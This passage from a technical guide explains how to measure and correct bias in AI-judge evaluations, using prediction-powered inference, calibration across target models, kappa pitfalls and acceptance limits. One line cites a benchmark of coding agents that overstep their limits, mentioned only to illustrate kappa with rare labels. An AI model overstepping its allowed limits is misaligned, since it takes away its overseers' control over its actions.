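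A simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows when this correction is worth making. A judge that avoids the extremes gives each of 1,000 papers one of six recommendations, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". If the recommendations count as 1 to 6, the judge's average equals the true average of 3.55, so its signed bias is zero (recomputed). But it gives the top two recommendations to only 20% of papers, when 25% deserve them. The correction uses 200 labelled papers and brings that share to 25%, while subtracting the signed bias would have left it at 20%.

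### Combining a few labels with many judge scores

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction for any kind of score. People label a random sample of outputs, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger one without labels. Then

corrected average = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human − judge) on the labelled outputs

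This is the same arithmetic as subtracting the signed bias, but the method also gives a valid confidence interval. It requires no assumption about why or how badly the judge errs. Its basic form requires both samples to come from the same pool of outputs.

The judge must also be independent of the labels, a condition that *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, keeps the one that best matches 200 human labels, and then estimates the bias from the same labels. The chosen prompt probably matches those labels better than it matches new ones, so the estimated bias will tend to be too small and the interval too narrow. Using separate labels to choose the prompt avoids this problem.

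The variance of the corrected average, which is its squared standard error, has two parts:

variance = spread² / labelled items + (standard deviation of judge scores)² / unlabelled items

Suppose people label 200 outputs and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average of the human labels alone has a standard error of 1.5/√200, or 0.106. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, the first part of the formula gives 1.0/√200, or 0.071. With 10,000 unlabelled outputs and judge scores that also have a standard deviation of 1.5, the second part raises the total only to 0.072. People would have to label 450 outputs to reach 0.071 without the judge.

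With a spread of 1.5, the standard error is 0.106 again and the judge contributes nothing. With a larger spread, using the judge makes the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the judge a weight, w:

corrected average = human average on the labelled outputs + w × (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. When the unlabelled sample is large, the best weight is the slope of the straight line that predicts human scores from judge scores, which the evaluator can estimate from the labelled outputs. The table assumes 200 labels, unlimited unlabelled outputs, and a standard deviation of 1.5 for both human and judge scores.

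| Spread | Correlation with human scores | Standard error, human labels alone | Standard error, w = 1 | Standard error, best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.106 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.106 | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.092 |
| 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.106 | 0.141 | 0.105 |

So a judge with a spread of 1.5 is still slightly useful if the evaluator gives it half weight.

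The size of the bias doesn't enter these calculations, so a large bias takes no more labels to remove than a small one. The number of labels needed depends on the scatter of the judge's errors, which the MAE doesn't measure. With 200 labels and unlimited unlabelled outputs, the corrected average is exact for a judge that is always 1.4 points too high. For the earlier judge with the same MAE, which was right on 80% of outputs and seven points too high on the rest, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.20.

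### When corrected judging beats human labels alone

If people have to label outputs anyway, an evaluator could average their labels and ignore the judge, which is sometimes the better choice for yes/no verdicts. The table compares the methods for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The true rate is 20%, people label a random sample of 200 outputs, and the supply of unlabelled outputs is unlimited.

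| Method | Standard error, in points | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 | 200 |
| Yes/no formula | 3.3 | 150 |
| Prediction-powered, w = 1 | 2.5 | 246 |
| Prediction-powered, best w | 2.1 | 350 |

The yes/no formula does worse than ignoring the judge, even though the judge is right 86% of the time. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with a large random sample of labels, the prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the yes/no formula and, with the best weight, is as precise as any method can be for yes/no labels.

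The formula is less precise because it uses a random sample only to measure the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share of harmful outputs in the sample, which is itself an estimate of the true rate. Because it doesn't rely on that share, the formula still works when harmful outputs are more or less common in the calibration set than in the outputs being scored. The weighted method is therefore the better choice when an evaluator can label a random sample of the outputs being scored, and the formula is better when the calibration set comes from somewhere else.

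These results depend on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, which is 0.43 in this example. The weighted method reduces the number of human labels needed by the same proportion, 43%. The yes/no formula improves on using human labels alone only if the squared correlation is above 0.5.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the same threshold in terms of the judge's error rates. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the formula to do better, and at 0.85 it does so only when the true rate is close to 50%. At 0.90, it does better for true rates between 17% and 83%. For a true rate of 5%, both would have to be about 0.96.

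None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena reached the threshold, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Newer judges may do better, but each Chatbot Arena label is a single user's vote, so even a judge that always predicted the majority preference would disagree with many of the labels. Its measured sensitivity and specificity would therefore stay well below 1.

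#### At most half the labels

A judge can save at most half of the labels, however many outputs it scores, if its verdicts agree with the true labels no more often than the target model answers correctly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove this for yes/no scores, such as whether an answer is correct, in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. They show that the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5 in this case, and that no unbiased method using the same kind of data can beat the weighted one.

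Suppose a target answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge with 90% agreement is then no more accurate than one that marks every answer correct, so its verdicts can't be very informative.

The direction of a judge's errors still affects how many labels it saves. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of this target's answers. The first makes equal numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so its bias is zero, and it saves 20% of the labels. The second makes only wrong rejections, so its bias is −10 points, but it saves 44% because every answer it accepts is certain to be right. The judge with the smallest bias may therefore not be the best choice for an evaluator who plans to correct the scores.

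The yes/no formula needs a squared correlation above 0.5 to beat human labels alone. The ceiling rules this out when the judge is no more accurate than the target.

Dorner and colleagues then measured how far a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed, using models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, a yes/no judge cut the number by more than half only when a leading model was judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using Llama 3.1 405B's stated probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped, but the reduction was still less than half when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the reduction was less than half for all six models judged.

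These MMLU judges had to answer the questions themselves, so a better target was bound to get some questions right that they got wrong. Many judges have an easier task than the target. The *LongDS-Bench* judge, for example, could compare each answer with a reference answer, and in the audit its squared correlation with human labels was 0.75 (recomputed). At that level, each human label is worth almost four used without the judge. Dorner and colleagues allow for this exception. Their ceiling rises from two to eight if, for example, the judge makes a quarter as many errors as the target.

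### One correction for several target models

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every new target model requires no further labels, but it can give worse results than no correction at all.

Suppose that 20% of the outputs from each of two targets are harmful. The judge has a specificity of 0.85 on the first target, as before, but 0.95 on the second, perhaps because the second refuses in plainer language. It reports 30% for the first target and 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 22%, for the second. Using the first target's error rates for both, the formula returns 20% for the first but (0.22 − 0.15) / 0.75, or about 9%, for the second. The correction therefore widens the false gap between the targets from 8 points to almost 11.

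This happens because the specificity terms cancel when the evaluator subtracts one corrected rate from the other:

corrected gap = reported gap / J

A shared correction therefore widens the gaps between targets without changing their order, so it can't fix a ranking that the judge got wrong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the error this causes in one target's rate. In its formula, the differences are the target's own sensitivity and specificity minus the shared ones:

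error = [true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] / J

For the second target, this is (0 − 0.80 × 0.10) / 0.75, or −10.7 points. When the true rate is low, a difference in specificity causes most of the error.

#### A test with a known answer

The same paper tests shared correction on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judges were given each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from an answer key, so they didn't depend on human raters agreeing. A third of the questions were used for calibration. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected gaps.

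| Subject and judge | True gap | Judge's gap | Shared formula | Separate formulas | Weighted method, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
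| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared formula uses Qwen's labels for both Qwen and Gemma. In maths, the two models are practically tied, but the formula shows Qwen ahead with high confidence. In biology, Gemma is ahead, but the formula puts it 22 to 33 points behind.

In biology, the evaluator would have had a warning, because J was only 0.09 to 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 to 0.53 on Qwen's, and the intervals for the difference excluded zero. The warning was much weaker in maths, where Mistral Large's J was 0.12 lower on Gemma's answers but the difference wasn't statistically significant (95% interval −0.25 to +0.02).

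Separate calibration requires more labels if each target gets a full set, as in the column of separate formulas. But the weighted method in the last column used the same total number of labels as the shared formula, split evenly between the two models. For close comparisons, splitting a fixed number of labels between the models was clearly better than using them all on one.

The weighted method still overstated Gemma's lead in biology, by about ten points with Mistral Large as the judge and nine with Gemma 4 31B. When a judge is this poor, the method gives it little weight and relies mostly on the labelled questions, which probably happened to favour Gemma. Both judges were tested with the same questions and labels, so the second result adds little independent confirmation of the first.

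A comparison can also be accurate without any correction. In law, Mistral Large estimated Gemma's accuracy at 72% and Qwen's at 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. It overrated both by 39 points, so the gap it found, 2.5 points, was almost exactly right. Applying the shared formula changed the gap to 12.6 points, with an interval from −7 to +37. Nobody could have known in advance that the two biases would match, and in most of the other comparisons they didn't.

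#### Pooling many judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from a shared correction. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models.

Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 has a J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of only 0.21. People found 95.4% of the best target's feedback valid and 86.5% of the worst's, a gap of 8.9 points. Such a judge would shrink that gap to 1.9 points.

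Jain and colleagues' correction treats each target's true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity as unknowns. With 14 targets and 14 judges, there are 42 unknowns and 196 observed acceptance rates. A regression finds the values that best reproduce the observed rates while staying close to the human results for the labelled targets. The correction assumes that each judge's error rates are the same on every target.

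The largest error by any single judge on the six labelled targets was 17.6 points. Letting any four of the 14 judges veto a piece of feedback reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. With human labels for five targets, the regression predicted the sixth with an error of 1.2 points. Without any labels, its largest error was 15.8 points, so its accuracy came mostly from the labels.

Jain and colleagues describe 1.2 as a twofold improvement on 2.8, but the 2.8 is the largest of six errors, while the 1.2 is the average error across six tests, each predicting one target with labels for the other five. The targets were also very similar. Four of the six had true rates between 92.8% and 93.5%, so predicting each target from the median of the other five, without a judge, would give an average error of 1.8 points (recomputed). The regression improves on that, but six similar targets can't show that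 sharing error rates is safe for an unusual one.

### Correcting single scores

All these methods correct averages. They either leave an output's score unchanged or shift it by a constant, so collecting more human labels doesn't reduce the scatter in individual scores.

A correction has to move different scores by different amounts to bring them closer to the human scores on single items. The simplest way is to fit a line that predicts the human score from the judge's score. Suppose both sets of scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and their correlation is 0.5. The line then halves each score's distance from the average, so a 9 becomes 7.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the MAE falls from 1.20 to 1.04.

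The drawback is that the corrected scores vary only half as much as the human ones. People would score about 9% of these outputs above 8, but only 0.4% of the corrected scores are that high, so anyone who used them to count excellent outputs would find almost none. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore tests separately how well a correction recovers the average, how accurate it is on single items, and how well it matches the overall distribution. Morandi also points out that a straight line can't correct a curved relation between judge and human scores, however many labels there are.

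*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible model called Bridge. It assumes that each output has a hidden score for its quality as people see it, and that the judge's hidden score is a multiple of that score plus an adjustment for features such as length. The evaluator fits the model to a small set of human labels, then uses it to convert the judge's scores into the probability of each possible human score.

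Bridge was tested with six judges on two data sets, one of ratings from 1 to 5 and one of votes from Chatbot Arena. With only 20 to 320 human labels and no features, it predicted human scores more accurately than the raw judges did, and its probabilities were better calibrated. It also did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities.

All six judges scored long responses lower than people did, after allowing for the other features. This is surprising because judges are reputed to favour length, and some benchmarks penalise long responses to compensate. If people like length even more than the judge does, such a penalty moves the judge's scores further from theirs. The result is an association in existing data, so it doesn't show the effect of making a response longer, and it depends on the statistical model being roughly right.

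Without human labels, an evaluator can't tell a judge's preference for length from a real difference in quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for judges that compare pairs of answers. If long answers win more often, they may be better or the judge may prefer length. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help. A correction that appears to separate the two relies on the assumption that length and quality are unrelated. Where better answers really are longer, it removes some of the real quality difference from the scores.

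They propose that an evaluator either use a few trusted labels to check whether the correction improves agreement, or show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that length changes while quality stays fixed. Among the 15 judges they tested, correcting for wordiness helped five cheap ones find many more of the best answers but did not help the leading models.

The newest method is meant to correct many such preferences at once. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a pairwise judge's stated probabilities to match human preferences within many groups of answers, including those from the judge's own model family. In its tests, the adjustment reduced the mismatch even for groups nobody had specified in advance, and it improved the judge's predictions of human preferences.

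## Writing and reading the validation report

An evaluator who corrects a judge's scores should still publish how the raw scores compared with the human ones, because other people may use the same judge on outputs that the correction doesn't fit. Whether they need the signed bias or the unsigned error depends on what they use the judge for.

| Use of the judge | Figure to check |
|---|---|
| Publishing a model's average score, or the rate of some behaviour | Signed bias on that model's outputs |
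| Ranking target models | Differences between their signed biases |
| Passing, blocking or flagging single outputs | MAE and the share of large errors |
| Deciding how many human labels to buy | Spread |

### An example of a results table

Suppose three target models each answer the same 400 prompts, and two people and an AI judge score every answer from 1 to 10. The figures are invented, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

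| Target | Items | Human mean | Judge mean | Signed bias | MAE | Spread | Human-to-human MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 6.80 | 7.00 | +0.20 (+0.08 to +0.32) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.04) | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| Q | 400 | 6.50 | 7.10 | +0.60 (+0.48 to +0.72) | 1.07 (1.00 to 1.15) | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| R | 400 | 5.10 | 5.60 | +0.50 (+0.35 to +0.65) | 1.26 (1.17 to 1.36) | 1.5 | 1.00 |

The judge's average overstates Q's score by 0.6 points. People rank P first, 0.3 points ahead of Q, but the judge's bias is 0.4 points higher for Q than for P, so it ranks Q first. If the two targets' d values correlate at 0.5 across prompts, the interval for that 0.4-point difference is 0.28 to 0.52. Readers can't calculate this from the table without the correlation, so the evaluator should publish the interval too. A single row for all three targets would show a bias of +0.43 and hide the reversed ranking.

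Suppose a filter judges each answer separately and passes those the judge scores 7 or higher. If the judge's errors are normally distributed, in much the same way at every score, an answer that people scored 6 has about a 25% chance of passing if P wrote it and 37% if Q did, although the MAEs for P and Q differ by only 0.1. On the same assumption, the judge is off by more than three points on about 1% of P's answers and 6% of R's. Real errors often have longer tails than a normal curve, so the evaluator should count the large errors and publish their share.

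The spread shows what further labels would achieve. Measuring the bias to within 0.1 takes about 550 items for P and 860 for R.

The last column gives a quick estimate of the noise floor. With two raters per item and normally distributed rater errors, the error in their average is typically half the difference between them. A perfect judge would therefore have an MAE of about 0.45 on P, and this judge's MAE is roughly twice that.

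### The text beside the table

The table needs a paragraph like this one:

> The difference is judge score minus human score, so a positive bias means the judge rated higher. The human raters and the judge used the same rubric and 1-to-10 scale. The 400 prompts are a simple random sample of the 9,000 in the benchmark, and all three models answered every one. Two people, drawn at random from a pool of 12 trained raters, scored each answer without seeing the judge's score or the model's name. The human reference is the unrounded mean of their scores. The judge was the 14 October 2026 version of ExampleJudge 2, run at temperature 0 with the prompt in the appendix. It scored each answer once, between 2 and 4 November. Nobody used these items to choose the judge or its prompt. The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples prompts.

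Rounding the human scores in a validation report can change the sign of a judge's measured bias. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language-model judges with cheaper judges that only return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They published each judge's signed bias, which they call its offset, beside its accuracy. In one data set of essays by English learners, 46.8% of the average human scores fell exactly halfway between two levels. The bias of one judge, Perplexity's Decider, was −0.46 levels when halves were rounded up, −0.23 against the unrounded averages, and +0.004 when halves were rounded down. The unrounded average is the best choice for measuring signed bias because it adds no rounding error.

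The judge's version and the dates matter because providers can update a model without changing its name. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that later requests using most of the model names in their study may return different verdicts. Even over a short period, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 items.

Readers need the sampling method to know which outputs the figures describe. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, compared essay-marking software with human markers on New Zealand's national writing test. According to a footnote, people marked only the essays close to the pass mark, so the results are about borderline essays. The software may err differently on very good or very bad ones.

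### When a number is missing

Most validations leave out at least one of these figures, but the others limit what it could be. A small MAE is the most useful figure to have on its own, because an MAE of 0.3, for example, rules out any bias larger than 0.3 in either direction. A small bias barely limits the MAE. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge with zero bias could have an MAE as high as 9 if people gave half of the outputs a 1 and the other half a 10, and the judge swapped the two scores.

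Knowing the spread narrows the range a good deal, and readers can often calculate it from the interval for the bias and the number of items. The average size of a set of differences never exceeds the square root of their mean square, so

MAE ≤ √(bias² + spread²)

For target P, the limit is √(0.04 + 1.44), or 1.22. The same inequality gives a minimum size for the bias when a report gives only the MAE and the spread. If the MAE is 1.5 and the spread is 0.9, the size of the bias must be at least √(1.5² − 0.9²), or 1.2 points, but its sign is unknown.

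If the judge and the human labels both use whole numbers, every mismatch is off by at least one point, so the MAE is at least the share of mismatches. On the learners' essays, a judge called Jev matched the human level 13.4% of the time, so its MAE was at least 0.87 levels (recomputed).

Readers should also check what is being averaged when a report uses an unfamiliar metric. For example, the "mean absolute deviation" in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's abstract is a mean absolute bias, not an MAE.

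For a yes/no judge, the agreement rate limits the bias. If fewer than 10% of the verdicts are wrong, the pass rate can't be off by more than 10 points. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. It reports that judges with more than 90% agreement may still be over 10 points away from the human score, which is impossible if both figures cover the same answers. One of the figures may be an average over several target models, or the two may cover different answers. The paper's general warning is still sound, because at 85% agreement the bias can be as large as 15 points, which is too much for most comparisons.

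Thakur and colleagues recommend Scott's pi, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. In their study, judges with a pi above 0.80 came within about 5 points of the human scores, but that isn't guaranteed for other judges. If both verdicts are about equally common, a pi of 0.80 means that 10% of verdicts are wrong, which can produce a bias of 10 points if all the errors go in the same direction.

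### Correlation and kappa are poor substitutes

The New Zealand test shows that correlation is a poor measure of bias. On one question, the software's marks correlated with human marks at 0.78 for both accuracy and content. The software's average mark for accuracy was almost the same as the human average, 2.43 against 2.44 on a scale from 1 to 4, but its average for content was 0.28 points below the human average.

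Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual agreement statistic for rating scales, penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. It does respond to bias, but only weakly:

QWK = 2 × correlation × SD of judge × SD of people / (SD of judge² + SD of people² + bias²)

Here SD is the standard deviation of each set of scores. If both SDs are 1 and the correlation is 0.85, QWK is 0.85 with no bias and 0.81 with a bias of 0.3. QWK depends on the square of the bias, so it doesn't show whether the judge scored higher or lower than the humans.

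Ordinary kappa can be higher for the more biased of two yes/no judges. Suppose people pass 60 of 100 outputs, and each judge gets 20 verdicts wrong. The first wrongly passes 10 and wrongly fails 10, so it has no bias, and its kappa is 0.58. The second wrongly fails 20, so it understates the pass rate by 20 points, but its kappa is 0.62. The second judge passes only 40 outputs where people pass 60, and this difference lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa. Scott's pi is also higher for the second judge, at 0.60 compared with 0.58.

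Kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is. If people flag 50 of 100 outputs, and a judge makes one false alarm and one miss, kappa is 0.96. If people flag only two and the judge makes the same two mistakes, kappa is 0.49. The bias is zero and the MAE is 2% in both cases. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, several judges had a kappa near or below zero for some types of violation, despite high raw agreement, because violations were rare.

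Raw agreement and kappa may not cover the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but a likelier cause is that their raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. For the judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 84.9% and kappa was 0.51. Chance alone would explain that gap only if chance agreement were (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or 69%, which is implausible for labels that they describe as balanced between "A", "B" and "tie". Neither measure shows which target models a judge favours.

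Agreement among judges is no better as evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven rating tasks. Of the 35 biases measured for three language models and two versions of Jev on these tasks, 31 were negative.

#### A correct ranking with unequal biases

A judge can rank models well despite poor agreement with humans on single answers. In the trivia study, a text-matching rule that accepted any answer containing a reference answer had a pi of only 0.64, and Mistral 7B had 0.66. But their rankings of the nine target models correlated with the human ranking at 0.99 and 0.98. They ranked the targets better than the best Llama judges, whose pi was 0.88, because their biases varied less from one target to the next. This is an early result, and the targets, which ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, were easier to rank than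 models closer in quality would have been.

A judge can rank models in the same order as people even if its bias differs from model to model. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro score three models from 0 to 5 on 280 tasks and compared its scores with three people's. They write that the judge typically scored 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than people and kept their ranking. Their published averages confirm the ranking but don't show a uniform offset. Here is the bias recomputed from those averages.

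| Target model | Text | Audio | Video | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.54 | +0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.37 |

The average signed error over all 12 cells is close to zero, even though the judge over-rated Gemini 2.5 and under-rated Qwen 2.5 on every kind of task. Adding 0.2 to each score, as suggested in the text, would move Gemini 2.5's scores further from the human ratings. On video, Gemini's lead over Phi-4 was 0.71 points in the human ratings and 1.42 in the judge's.

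The judge may favour its own family, or it may use a wider range of scores than people do. People also scored Gemini highest, so we can't tell from these averages which explanation is right. The judge ranked the models in the same order as people did because the gaps between the human scores were large enough. On image tasks, people put Qwen 0.47 points ahead of Phi-4, but the judge put it only 0.08 ahead, so it would have reversed the order if the human gap had been slightly smaller.

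### How large is too large?

Essay scoring has had fixed limits for over a decade. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed separate limits for different kinds of error. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, list three of them:

- The software's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.
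- Its quadratic weighted kappa with human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Its agreement with people should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two people.

The framework treats differences within subgroups of test takers separately from the overall difference. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) show why this is necessary in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, which describes notable differences between software and human averages for certain demographic groups on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. For an AI judge, the subgroups are the target models.

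New Zealand's results show that limits on bias and agreement detect different problems. The software marked four questions on four qualities each, giving 16 combinations. Its average bias was −0.12 standard deviations, which is inside the limit, but four combinations were outside it, and the worst was −0.45. Seven combinations had a QWK below 0.70. Only two failed both limits, so a limit on agreement alone would not have detected two of the four large biases.

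#### The case for fixed limits

A fixed limit prevents an evaluator from choosing a standard after seeing the results, and readers can apply it to judges from different teams. It is also practical for routine work. Texas used these limits for 9.7 million answers to its school reading and writing tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. All 24 questions met them on a random sample of answers also scored by people. The comparison left out answers that the software or the raters had flagged as unusual, so the result applies to ordinary answers. Texas also had people determine the final score for 28% of the answers, including those where the software had low confidence.

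#### The case for starting from the decision

The limits have a weak basis. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that at 0.70 the software accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores. Liu and colleagues call the choice of thresholds for kappa "rather arbitrary" and use a more graded scale for their own low-stakes questions.

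A limit in standard deviations also changes with the sample. Suppose the limit is 0.15 standard deviations. If human scores have a standard deviation of 2, a bias of 0.3 points is just acceptable. Adding more very good and very bad outputs could raise the standard deviation to 3, which would raise the limit to 0.45 points without any improvement in the judge. The limit is also too loose for rankings. One target could have a bias of +0.14 standard deviations and another −0.14. Both would pass, but the measured gap between their scores would be off by 0.28 standard deviations, or 0.56 points if the standard deviation is 2.

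Casabianca and colleagues looked for a standard based on how scoring errors affect final scores. They took real answers from an English test for schoolchildren and made the software's scores for one question worse in controlled ways, by adding noise, shifting the average or changing the range, then examined how the children's final scores changed. The question was worth 2 of the test's 43 points, and they repeated the experiment with shorter tests, where it counted for more. A benchmark result is often just the judge's average score, so a bias that hardly matters for one test question could be far too large for a benchmark.

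An evaluator can work backwards from a decision in the same way. Suppose a company will release a model only if people would call fewer than 2% of its outputs harmful, and the judge reports 1.4%. The release would be a mistake only if the judge under-rates harm by 0.6 points or more, so the interval for the bias must lie entirely above −0.6 points. The interval's upper end doesn't matter, so a symmetrical limit would reject some judges that are safe for this purpose. For a filter, the limit should be a maximum rate for each kind of wrong decision, set according to how serious that kind is.

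The drawback is that someone has to know the decision in advance. A benchmark's publisher can't foresee every use of its scores, so fixed limits are a reasonable first screen, provided the full table lets readers apply stricter ones. An evaluator with a particular decision to make should instead set the limit that decision implies before testing the judge against it, as in an equivalence test.
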